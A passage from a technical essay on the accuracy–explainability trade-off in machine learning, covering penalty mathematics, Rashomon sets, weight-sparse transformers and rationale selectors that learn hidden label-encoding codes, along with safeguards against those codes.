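A straight line used as the predictor would have a loss of 0.0889. At λ = 10, the predictor has lost 83% of its advantage over that line. At λ = 0.1, it has lost less than 1%, yet the explanation loss is already 17% lower. The first gains in explainability barely reduce accuracy because prediction loss is flat around its minimum. A small step away from the minimum raises prediction loss in proportion to the square of the step, while explanation loss falls in proportion to the step itself. This is probably one reason why light penalties often cause no measurable drop in accuracy in experiments.

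The same result holds for targets other than the parabola when the losses are squared, the predictor is fully flexible and the explainer is linear. The jointly optimal predictor keeps the part of the target that the explainer can express and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 + λ). Let V be the extra prediction loss from using the best explainer as the predictor. Prediction loss rises by V·(λ/(1 + λ))², and explanation loss is V/(1 + λ)².

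The California housing results of Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos allow a rough check of the formula. Their lightly penalised network had an error of 0.204 and the linear model 0.410, so V is about 0.21. Their heaviest penalty corresponds to λ = 9, where the formula predicts a rise in error of 0.17 and a mismatch of 0.002, and the measured values were 0.20 and 0.0006. At equal weights the formula predicts 0.05 for each, and the measured values were 0.10 and 0.025. The formula gets the overall pattern right, but the real networks ended up more linear than it predicts, perhaps because networks tend to learn the linear part of a task first.

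### Why local explainers cost less

Now let the explainer fit a separate line around each point x₀, covering only inputs from x₀ − w to x₀ + w. Write x = x₀ + u, so that u runs from −w to w. The predictor's output is then

a(x₀ + u)² + b = (ax₀² + b) + 2ax₀u + au²

The line can fit every term except the last. The variance of u² is w⁴·4/45, so the explanation loss is a²w⁴·4/45. The joint optimum then becomes a = 1/(1 + λw⁴).

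At λ = 10, a falls to 0.09 with a global line, but only to 0.62 with w = 0.5 and to 0.999 with w = 0.1. This helps explain why ExpO, which penalises only local misfit, lost so little accuracy. Its small penalty weights also helped.

If the predictor's output jumps suddenly by h, only neighbourhoods that include the jump incur a penalty, and averaging over all neighbourhoods gives an explanation loss of h²w/15. Halving w therefore only halves the penalty on a jump, while it cuts the penalty on a parabola by a factor of sixteen. As a result, a local penalty mostly removes jumps, such as the one in the bank's network for mortgage holders who recently changed jobs, and leaves gentle curves alone.

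Requiring local explanations sacrifices little accuracy, partly because each explanation only has to hold near one input. A formula that holds within w of one applicant may be wrong for the next. As w shrinks towards zero, any smooth network meets this requirement, however complicated it is overall.

### When a simple model predicts just as well

In the parabola example, only one function is perfectly accurate, but on real data sets several different models are often about equally accurate. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best model's, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that this set usually contains at least one simple model.

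If it does, and the explainer can copy that model, the penalty works as a tie-breaker. Among equally accurate predictors, even a tiny λ favours the one that is easiest to explain, and accuracy stays the same. The predictor can be made simpler still if the designer tolerates some loss of accuracy. If the designer of the parabola predictor considers a loss of 0.001 negligible, every a above 0.894 is acceptable, and the lowest of these reduces the explanation loss by a fifth.

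Semenova, Rudin and Parr study when such models exist in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They start by observing that standard algorithms perform about equally well on many data sets. Their Rashomon ratio is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the space of models. A large ratio suggests that simple models are among the good ones, and the paper proves this under certain assumptions. For example, if simple models are scattered densely enough through the space, any large enough region of good models must contain one.

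Noise in the data makes it more likely that a simple model will perform well, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Complex models fit the noise and then do worse on new data, so an analyst who checks for this moves to a simpler class of models. On 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one, was larger for simpler classes of decision trees and linear models. The analyst may therefore find an even simpler model in the new class that performs well. This fits Rudin's examples, since loan repayment and rearrest are hard to predict from people's records. There is less reason to expect a simple model to perform well at recognising objects in photographs, where people agree on nearly every label.

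In the broadest count, a team that included Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp compared black-box and explainable models on nearly 100 benchmark data sets for classification. INSEAD Knowledge reports that on almost 70% of them, an explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. On the rest, the replacement would presumably have reduced accuracy.

Sometimes the choice of inputs allows the same freedom. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one on telephone customers and one on smoking. The researchers then trained models on the five best-understood of the ten most useful features, and report that performance stayed high. The study is a small proof of concept, and participants did not have to be part of the explanations' intended audience.

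Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, doubt that the Rashomon argument covers every field. For decades, researchers in image recognition and language processing got poor results from features they designed by hand or derived with simple algorithms. Deep networks that learned their own features then did far better. Crook and colleagues conclude that some tasks depend on patterns too complex and spread out across the inputs for a simple model to use. One of their examples is large language models, which learned to produce coherent text as they grew.

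The long failure to find simple models for language and images doesn't prove that none exist, but I don't expect anyone to find a short rule for predicting the next word. The premise that complex models are more accurate is therefore probably true for language and images, but it is close to false for many tables of records. Even for those tables, the simple model has to suit the explainer. If the Rashomon set (the models with close to the best accuracy) contains a short decision tree but no nearly linear model, training with a linear explainer will still reduce accuracy.

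### When a penalty improves accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyse the trade-off in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked a subset H_I of the available classifiers H as interpretable. They then ask whether picking the classifier with the fewest training errors from H or from H_I gives the lower risk, meaning the probability of an error on new data.

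The risk R of the chosen classifier ĥ splits into two parts:

R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)]

with each minimum taken over the set the learner searches. The first part, the approximation error, is the risk of the best classifier in the set. It can only rise when the set shrinks from H to H_I. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra risk from picking the wrong classifier because the training data are limited. A smaller set usually offers fewer ways to be misled, so this part often falls.

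Dziugaite and colleagues bound the estimation error by twice the largest gap between training error and risk anywhere in the set. The factor of two arises because the learner can be misled in two ways: the chosen classifier can look better than it is, and the best one can look worse. With m training examples, the largest gap is at most on the order of

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, d is 3.

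With far more data than d requires, estimation error is negligible for both sets, so requiring interpretability reduces accuracy by exactly the rise in approximation error, which may be zero. With less data, the fall in estimation error can offset that rise, and if the fall is larger, the interpretable classifier is more accurate.

If H contains an almost perfect classifier, however, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the set. Suppose m = 1,000,000 examples. Ignoring constants, a complex set of capacity 10,000 that contains such a classifier would have a bound of about 0.01. A simple set of capacity 100 that can't fit the data well would have the same bound, so choosing the simple set wouldn't lower the bound.

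Noise in the parabola example shows how this works for a penalty. Suppose each observed output is x² plus noise with variance 1, and the training data contain n evenly spread examples. Without a penalty, uncertainty about the curvature adds about 1/n to the expected error. The penalty multiplies the estimated curvature by 1/(1 + λ), which reduces the effect of noise but also flattens the real curve. The expected error from the curved part is

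(4/45) · (λ/(1 + λ))² + (1/n) · (1/(1 + λ))²

| λ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

Even the heaviest penalty improves accuracy with ten examples, but all three penalties reduce it with a thousand. The best weight is λ = 11.25/n, so some penalty always helps here, but only a tiny one helps when there is plenty of data. The small accuracy improvements that some teams report for joint training may therefore result more from the size of their data sets than from explainability.

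Dziugaite and colleagues also count a classifier as interpretable if a simple surrogate approximates it well, so their analysis covers explainers that imitate the predictor. But the analysis requires that the training examples not affect which classifiers count as interpretable. Joint training usually measures explanation loss on those same examples, and the paper leaves that case open.

### Simple models that are hard to find

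A simple model can exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example with rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. For instance, a bank might approve applicants who have a high income and no debt, or a long work history and a deposit, or a guarantor. Such a rule is fairly easy to read, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can reliably learn rules like this in a reasonable time when it must state its answer in the same form.

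The problem becomes tractable if the learner may write the rule differently. Any "A or B or C" rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. An algorithm can check every possible triple of conditions and keep those that fit the data. With 40 yes-or-no fields, there are 80 possible conditions and 80³ = 512,000 ordered triples. But the resulting list may be unreadable, and the amount of data needed grows with the cube of the number of fields instead of in proportion to it.

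Here the readable rule and the unreadable list make exactly the same predictions, so requiring interpretability adds no approximation error. A learner restricted to the readable form may still end up with a worse model because it can't find the right rule. Gradient descent on a joint loss could fail in the same way, and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like an unavoidable trade-off.

### Whether people find the simpler model easier to explain

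All of this assumes that people find a model easier to understand if a simple explainer can copy it. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested something close to that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained two kinds of interpretable model and two kinds of black box on two public-policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, to decide which properties tax inspectors should visit.

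Bell and colleagues showed participants the profile of a student or a house and asked them to predict the model's output. In a second task, participants also saw the output and had to name the feature that contributed most to it. Participants did best with black boxes on both tasks and in both domains, but the difference in explainability between black boxes and interpretable models was not statistically significant. Extra information sometimes confused participants. For example, when they saw the diagram of a decision tree, many named the top feature as the most important, whether or not it was.

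The study compared separately trained models, and a difference that isn't significant could still be real. It also tested whether people could anticipate a model's output, which doesn't require knowing how the model works. Still, its result is a good reason not to treat a low explanation loss as proof that people understand the model. ExpO's participants did benefit from simpler local behaviour, but their task closely matched the ExpO penalty. If a penalty reduces accuracy and the intended users understand the model no better, the loss of accuracy has brought no benefit.

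### Losses on rare cases

Bell and colleagues found that black boxes and interpretable models were about equally accurate overall. The black boxes did better only on measures specific to the problem, such as precision in the top 25%, which is the share of students who really are at risk among the quarter that the model ranks as most at risk. A school that can help only a quarter of its students cares more about this measure than about overall accuracy.

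Joint training could hide losses of accuracy in a similar way. Suppose 2% of the bank's applicants have both a mortgage and a new job, and their true probability of repaying is 0.3 lower than any linear formula would predict. With squared losses, a global linear explainer and λ = 1, the predictor keeps about half of this difference, so it overestimates their probability of repaying by about 0.15. But the average squared error over all applicants rises by only 0.02 × 0.15² = 0.00045, which most experiments would not detect.

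Direct evidence on whether this happens is scarce. The figures given earlier for ExpO, PEAR and the jointly trained surrogates are averages over whole test sets. The closest thing to a test is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse language models, whose weights are mostly zero, with ordinary "dense" ones. They compared the models' losses on individual tokens, the words or pieces of text that a model predicts. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

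This makes it less likely that simplification produces an entirely new set of failures. But a correlation can stay high even if the sparse model does somewhat worse on everything that was already difficult, and rare cases tend to be difficult. A designer could check more directly by training the predictor with and without the penalty and comparing errors on the inputs where the two versions disagree most.

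### Weight-sparse transformers as a measured frontier

The same OpenAI project gives an unusually clear measurement of how much accuracy a language model loses when it is made simpler. The team trains the network with a limit on its number of connections and without an explainer, then measures how small a part of the network can do a given job.

The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on Python code. After each training step, all but the largest weights in every weight matrix were set to zero. The permitted number of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. The models also kept only about a quarter of the activations, the numbers that pass between parts of the network.

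To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must decide whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task well when all activations outside it were fixed at their averages. The measure of interpretability is the average number of connections in these circuits.

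The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model on these tasks at equal loss on Python code. The sparse circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. An attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the kind to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits from the full network severely harmed performance on their tasks, so the network depends on them.

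Like sparsity and width, the amount of training text affects the trade-off. More text improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger, as one would expect if some of what the model learns later is complicated.

These circuits are incomplete explanations. The paper reports that they don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness that checks whether performance stays the same when internal values the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped. The tasks are also simple and chosen by hand, so the factor of 16 may not hold for harder behaviour.

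### A readable circuit that fails on long lists

One circuit decides whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It works in three steps:

1. It detects each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these detections over all the preceding text, as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold and outputs two closing brackets if it is high enough.

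Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The team predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. They could also make the model add an extra bracket to a flat list by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

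Similarly capable dense models also fell for the long-list attack, so the failure isn't peculiar to sparse models, even though it looks like accuracy lost by forcing a network to be simple. Dense networks may rely on a similar shortcut. In this case, the simpler network made an existing weakness easier to find.

### The price in computation, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is their main disadvantage, and comparing models at equal loss leaves it out. Part of the reason is that computations with scattered nonzero weights mostly can't use the fastest units on a chip. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A developer with a fixed budget who wanted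 a sparse model would have to accept a much less capable one.

In his post announcing the paper, Leo Gao therefore says that frontier models are unlikely ever to be trained this way. The aim is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so that researchers could study it to learn how larger models work. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency by developing more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. It adds that there is no guarantee the approach will extend to more capable systems.

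The team has tried the second of these with what they call bridges. They take a finished dense model and train a sparse model alongside it. At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training adds three others:

- The first measures how far each translation is from the activations it should reproduce.
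- The second starts a computation in the dense model, finishes it in the sparse one, and compares the output with the dense model's own.
- The third does the same in the opposite direction.

The dense model doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. In effect, the sparse model is a post hoc explainer that must match the dense model at each layer as well as in its final output. This is stricter than matching outputs alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models compute in the same way.

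To test the bridges, the researchers changed one activation in a four-layer sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one. They then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it began with "while", also worked, but less strongly. Both examples were hand-picked and used small models, and the team describes the results as preliminary.

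### Follow-ups on individual weights and attention

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits and asked whether they have a describable purpose. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, the rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of all text positions. It also had to meet these thresholds reliably on text not used to write it.

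| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The two short-story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of describable weights about sixfold. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights failed the test, so a small circuit for one task doesn't mean a person could understand the whole network. Drori (2026) built the sparse model with a sparse core and a dense output layer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that this design loses less capability than making the whole network sparse.

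Simplifying only the attention mechanism takes less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a trained model and trains it further so that each position in the text draws on fewer others, while holding the original loss steady. This reverses the constrained training described earlier, seeking the simplest model within a limit on prediction loss rather than the most accurate model within a limit on explanation loss. It measures how much simpler the model can become with almost no loss of accuracy.

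It seems that attention can be simplified quite a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that performance stays close to the original after training removes attention connections, and suggests that many of those connections were redundant. So even a language model can have near-equivalents that are simpler in some respects. But the training leaves the rest of the network as dense as before, and the paper warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations of the model's behaviour.

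## Explanations made of selected inputs, and the hidden codes they can carry

Selective rationales restrict the input a predictor uses, whereas making a network sparse or nearly linear restricts its computation. The explainer, here called the selector, picks a few words from a text, called the rationale. As in the arrangement described earlier, the predictor receives only what the explainer passes on, but it can be arbitrarily complex. The choice of words also carries information, and two modules that train together can learn to use it as a code.

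### Short and sufficient selections

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) pioneered this set-up in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted rationales that were short but enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training data contain texts and correct answers but no human-marked rationales, so the selector has to learn which words matter.

Let z_t be 1 if the selector shows word t and 0 if it hides it. For a text x with correct answer y, the cost is

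(f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ · Σ z_t + λ₂ · Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where f(z, x) is the predictor's output from the visible words. The first term is the prediction loss. The second charges λ₁ for each visible word. The third charges λ₂ for each switch between hidden and visible, which favours phrases over scattered words. Showing words 3, 4 and 5 of a ten-word text costs 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while showing words 2, 5 and 9 costs 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

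Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, which average 145 words and come with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For 994 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence covered. When the task was to predict the appearance rating, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for a network that ranked words by attention weight and 38% for a linear model. For palate, the selector's figure was 80%.

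These results depended on which reviews the team used for training. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict one rating fairly well from words about another. To prevent this, the team chose the reviews whose ratings for different aspects diverged most.

### Training a yes-or-no choice

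Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but a word is either visible or hidden. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output a probability for each selection and minimise the expected cost. They can't compute this expectation exactly, because a 145-word text has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Instead they sample a few selections and use the identity

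gradient of expected cost = average of cost(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)

where p(z | x) is the probability of selection z. In effect, training makes each sampled selection less likely in proportion to its cost. This is a form of REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the selector shows a certain word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 with the word visible and 0.3 with it hidden. The true gradient of the expected loss with respect to that probability is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. A sample with the word visible gives an estimate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and one with it hidden gives −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. These average to the correct −0.2, but half of the samples have the wrong sign. The noise gets worse with many words, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns that the estimates may have high variance because there are so many possible rationales to explore.

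Later methods mostly avoid this noise by sampling in a way that lets gradients pass through. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), for example, produces its yes-or-no masks with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random values to the selector's scores and uses a smooth function to push the results towards 0 or 1.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) uses a distribution called HardKuma. It starts with a random number between 0 and 1 and stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1. Values below 0 then become exactly 0, and values above 1 become exactly 1. With both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between. The selector sets the shape parameters for each word, and the gradient passes through the formula that turns a uniform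 random number into a draw.

Values of z between 0 and 1 weaken the explanation a little. A word with z = 0.4 reaches the predictor at reduced strength, but a reader who sees only the highlighted words can't tell it from a word with z = 1.

### Fixing the share of visible words

With a fixed λ₁, a designer can't know in advance how many words the selector will show. The HardKuma formula solves this by giving the exact probability that each word is hidden. The expected number of visible words is the sum of 1 − P(z_t = 0) over the text, and the designer can control it directly with gradient descent.

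Bastings and colleagues choose a target share of words to show and enforce it with a self-adjusting λ, as in the constrained training described earlier. On the beer reviews, the selector showed exactly that share, 13% for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. Its precision on palate was 90%, compared with about 80% for the original method at the same length. Under the same constraint, training with the original yes-or-no sampling became unstable and sometimes ended with every word visible.

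### Accuracy compared with full-text models

Hiding most of the input should reduce accuracy if the hidden part contains useful evidence. *The Explanation Game* compares both kinds of selector with a network that receives the full text and a linear model that receives all the words but ignores their order. The first two data sets are film reviews, AG News is news stories sorted by topic, and Yelp is customer reviews.

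| Data set | Full text | Original selector | HardKuma selector | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 86.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| IMDB | 91.8% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| AG News | 96.3% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Yelp | 75.8% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

On both sets of film reviews, the original selector did worse than the linear model, so the network lost its whole advantage over that model. On IMDB, HardKuma kept about three-quarters of the advantage with an average of 24 visible words, compared with 39 for the original selector. Much of the original method's loss therefore seems to come from noisy training rather than from the missing words.

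Bastings and colleagues found small losses too. On a harder version of SST with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma scored 45.8% on test data while using about 40% of the words. The original method scored 42.2% and the full-text model 47.4%, with a margin of 0.8. They write that HardKuma matches full-text performance when it uses this share of the words, which is true on their validation data but not quite on the test data. They also applied HardKuma to the links between words in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping 8.5% of the links reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 85.5%.

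Selecting only part of the input can also improve a model's performance. Lei and colleagues trained a model to find similar questions on a technical forum, where posts are full of irrelevant detail. Its retrieval score (mean average precision) was 53.0 with the full body of each question, 54.6 with about 12% of the words, and 55.6 with a third of them.

All of these scores come from predictors trained together with their selectors, so they measure how well the pair does, which doesn't establish that the visible words contain enough evidence for the answer.

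### A full stop for good reviews, a comma for bad ones

Suppose a selector reads the full text of a beer review and classifies it as positive or negative. It then shows the predictor one full stop if the review is positive and one comma if it is negative, which is almost always possible because nearly every review contains both marks. The predictor learns this code. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor's accuracy is 100%, even though the single character it sees has nothing to do with the beer.

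An independent predictor that never learned the code would be 50% accurate on the same selections if half the reviews are positive, because full stops and commas are about as common in good reviews as in bad ones. The gap between 100% and 50% comes from the code. Conveying the label through the choice of inputs in this way is called label encoding.

The joint loss is lower with such a code. Suppose an honest selector shows 14 words of evidence, from which the predictor gets 18% of reviews wrong. A selector that uses the code can first classify the full text, with an error rate of 13%, and then show one character. If the loss adds 0.01 for each visible word, the totals are 0.32 for the evidence and 0.14 for the code. The code has a lower error rate and shows less text, so raising the penalty to get shorter explanations widens the gap and makes the problem worse.

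The code can arise during training without anyone designing it. An untrained selector might, by chance, show the full stop in 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones. The predictor can then lower its loss slightly by treating a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. That gives the selector a gradient towards showing full stops more often in positive reviews, which makes the sign more reliable. Punctuation and rating are unrelated in the reviews themselves, so the correlation comes from the selector's choice of what to show.

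A selector that reveals one word of a 145-word review has 145 positions to choose from, so its choice can encode any of 145 messages. Distinguishing two classes takes only two messages, and the others can convey how confident the prediction should be.

### A digit classifier that needs one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that two popular explanation methods, L2X and INVASE, can end up with codes like this. To find the features that matter for each input, both methods train a selector together with a new predictor. L2X selects a fixed number of features, while INVASE penalizes each feature selected.

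The paper proves that such codes are optimal under certain conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with the number of visible features, then the best joint solution shows at most one feature per input. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The paper also proves a similar result for uncertain labels, where different selections stand for different probabilities.

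To test whether this happens in practice, the team used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each method, they chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five percentage points of a model given the full image. They then gave the selections to EVAL-X, an independent evaluator whose training is described below.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
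|---|---|---|
| Full image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96% accuracy with a single pixel. Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the pixel's position. The rule for choosing the selection size made this outcome more likely, because a designer who wants the shortest accurate explanation will pick the one with the most efficient code.

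INVASE seems to have failed differently. It showed much the same pixels for every digit, which suggests poor optimisation more than a deliberate-looking code. BASE-X, a version of the paper's own method, REAL-X, with the predictor trained jointly, encoded some 1s and 7s by showing few pixels or none. Since the two versions otherwise use the same optimisation, the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is the clearest measure of how joint training affected the explanations.

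The result was similar for chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor scored 75.0%, close to the full-image model's 78.0%, but EVAL-X scored only 54.0% from the same selections. Guessing would score about 50%.

### Explanations that leave out the deciding feature

A selection can contain only relevant evidence and still omit something important. Suppose the bank's best model judges self-employed applicants by their company accounts and employees by their salaries. A selector can show accounts for self-employed applicants and salaries for employees. The predictor infers employment status from which field is visible, so the status never has to appear in the explanation, even though it affects every decision.

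Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control flow feature, and they prove that the joint objective rewards leaving it out. In their artificial data, the sign of one variable decided which of the others determined the label. L2X selected this variable in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the data set. In theory, both should have left it out every time. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections to incomplete optimisation, and L2X's to a selection limit that allowed more features than it needed. REAL-X always selected the variable, but up to 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

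This kind of omission is harder to notice than a lone comma. An applicant who reads "we looked at your company accounts" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Degenerate selections in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues (2019) call these codes degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Besides the code that uses the full stop and the comma, they describe one in which the selector shows the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other.

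They started with a different problem, the original method's lower accuracy. On the beer reviews, with the ratings turned into two classes, it scored 82.1% with 10% of the words visible, while the full-text model scored 87.6%. They suspected that the selector often failed to identify the label it was supposed to justify, so they first trained an ordinary classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the selector.

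Accuracy rose to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. One review complained of a cloudy beer that looked "pretty gross" and had "no head, no lacing". The new selector picked a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. A selector that starts with the answer can easily learn to encode it in its selection.

To measure what the selections left out, the team trained another predictor on the unselected words of reviews that discussed only appearance. It was right 85.8% of the time, almost as often as a full-text model, so most of the evidence was still in the unselected words.

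### Two modules stuck on a poor selection

Joint training can also settle on a bad selection without any code. Researchers call this interlocking. Suppose the task is to predict a beer's appearance rating, and early in training the selector mostly shows words about smell, which predict appearance moderately well. The predictor learns to use them. The loss then depends on what both modules do:

| | Predictor has learned smell words | Predictor has learned appearance words |
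|---|---|---|
| Selector shows smell words | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Selector shows appearance words | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The loss would be lower if both modules switched to appearance words. But if only one switches, the selector passes on words that the predictor doesn't use, and the loss rises to 0.50. Training can therefore stay at 0.30, because neither module can lower the loss alone.

Random sampling can fix this, because the selector occasionally shows the predictor appearance words by chance, and the predictor can learn from them. This happens less often as the selector's choices become less random. Starting with a predictor that can already handle many different selections also helps.

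Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the original method often gets stuck in a similar way. When they combined the selector that receives a predicted label with a safeguard against codes, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 82.1% for the original method. The combined method still selected 10% of the words and matched human annotations about as well. A tenth of the words can therefore support much better predictions than the original method made, unless some of the code got past the safeguard.

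### An evaluator trained on random selections

To test whether a selection contains real evidence, a researcher needs a predictor that can handle partial inputs but has not learned the selector's patterns. A model trained only on full inputs is unsuitable because it may respond unpredictably when most of the input is missing. A model retrained on the selector's outputs can handle missing parts, but it can also learn the code, and in the punctuation example it would soon reach 100% accuracy.

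EVAL-X instead trains on random selections. For every training example, it hides each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, and learns to predict the label from the rest. A full stop is then as likely to be visible in a bad review as in a good one, so its visibility gives no information about the label. With enough data and capacity, EVAL-X learns the true probability of each label given the values of the visible features.

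REAL-X builds the same idea into training. It trains the predictor only on random selections, and trains the selector to find small selections from which this predictor is accurate. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn a code from them. Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor first and the selector afterwards, and got similar results.

Two board-certified radiologists compared the methods on 50 chest X-rays. Without knowing which method had produced each selection, they ranked the selections by whether each one gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

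Random selections rarely prepare the evaluator for short rationales, though. Half of a 145-word review is about 72 words, and the number selected rarely differs from this by more than 15. A 14-word rationale is far smaller than almost anything the evaluator has seen in training, so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The team checked EVAL-X against separate models trained for each selection and found similar scores, but this check is only feasible with few features, since even 11 allow 2,048 selections. Varying the share of hidden features during training would probably help with longer inputs.

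The second weakness is more fundamental. Two loan applicants might both have a missed payment and a steady job, and differ only in their postcodes, which predict that the first will default and the second will repay. A selector with access to the postcodes can show the missed payment for the first applicant and the steady job for the second. An independent evaluator finds that missed payments do predict default and steady jobs do predict repayment, so both explanations pass. REAL-X's objective rewards this cherry-picking whenever the chosen evidence predicts the right label better than the postcode would by itself. EVAL-X can establish that the visible features support the answer, but not why the selector chose them.

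### Penalising evidence left outside

Yu and colleagues chose a different safeguard. They add a third module, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector hides. The selector has to help the main predictor and frustrate this adversary. Its loss includes the term

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where L_p is the main predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin. The penalty disappears once the hidden words are worse evidence than the visible ones by at least h. If the selector shows only a full stop, the complement predictor receives the rest of the review and does very well. With L_p and L_c both at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5.

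On the beer reviews with 10% of the words visible, the adversary had these effects:

| Selector | Accuracy | Match with human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original with adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Given the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Given the predicted label, with adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% |

For the selector that receives the predicted label, the adversary repaired nearly all the damage to the rationales and reduced accuracy by less than one point. On the review of the cloudy beer, the selector's choices now included "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

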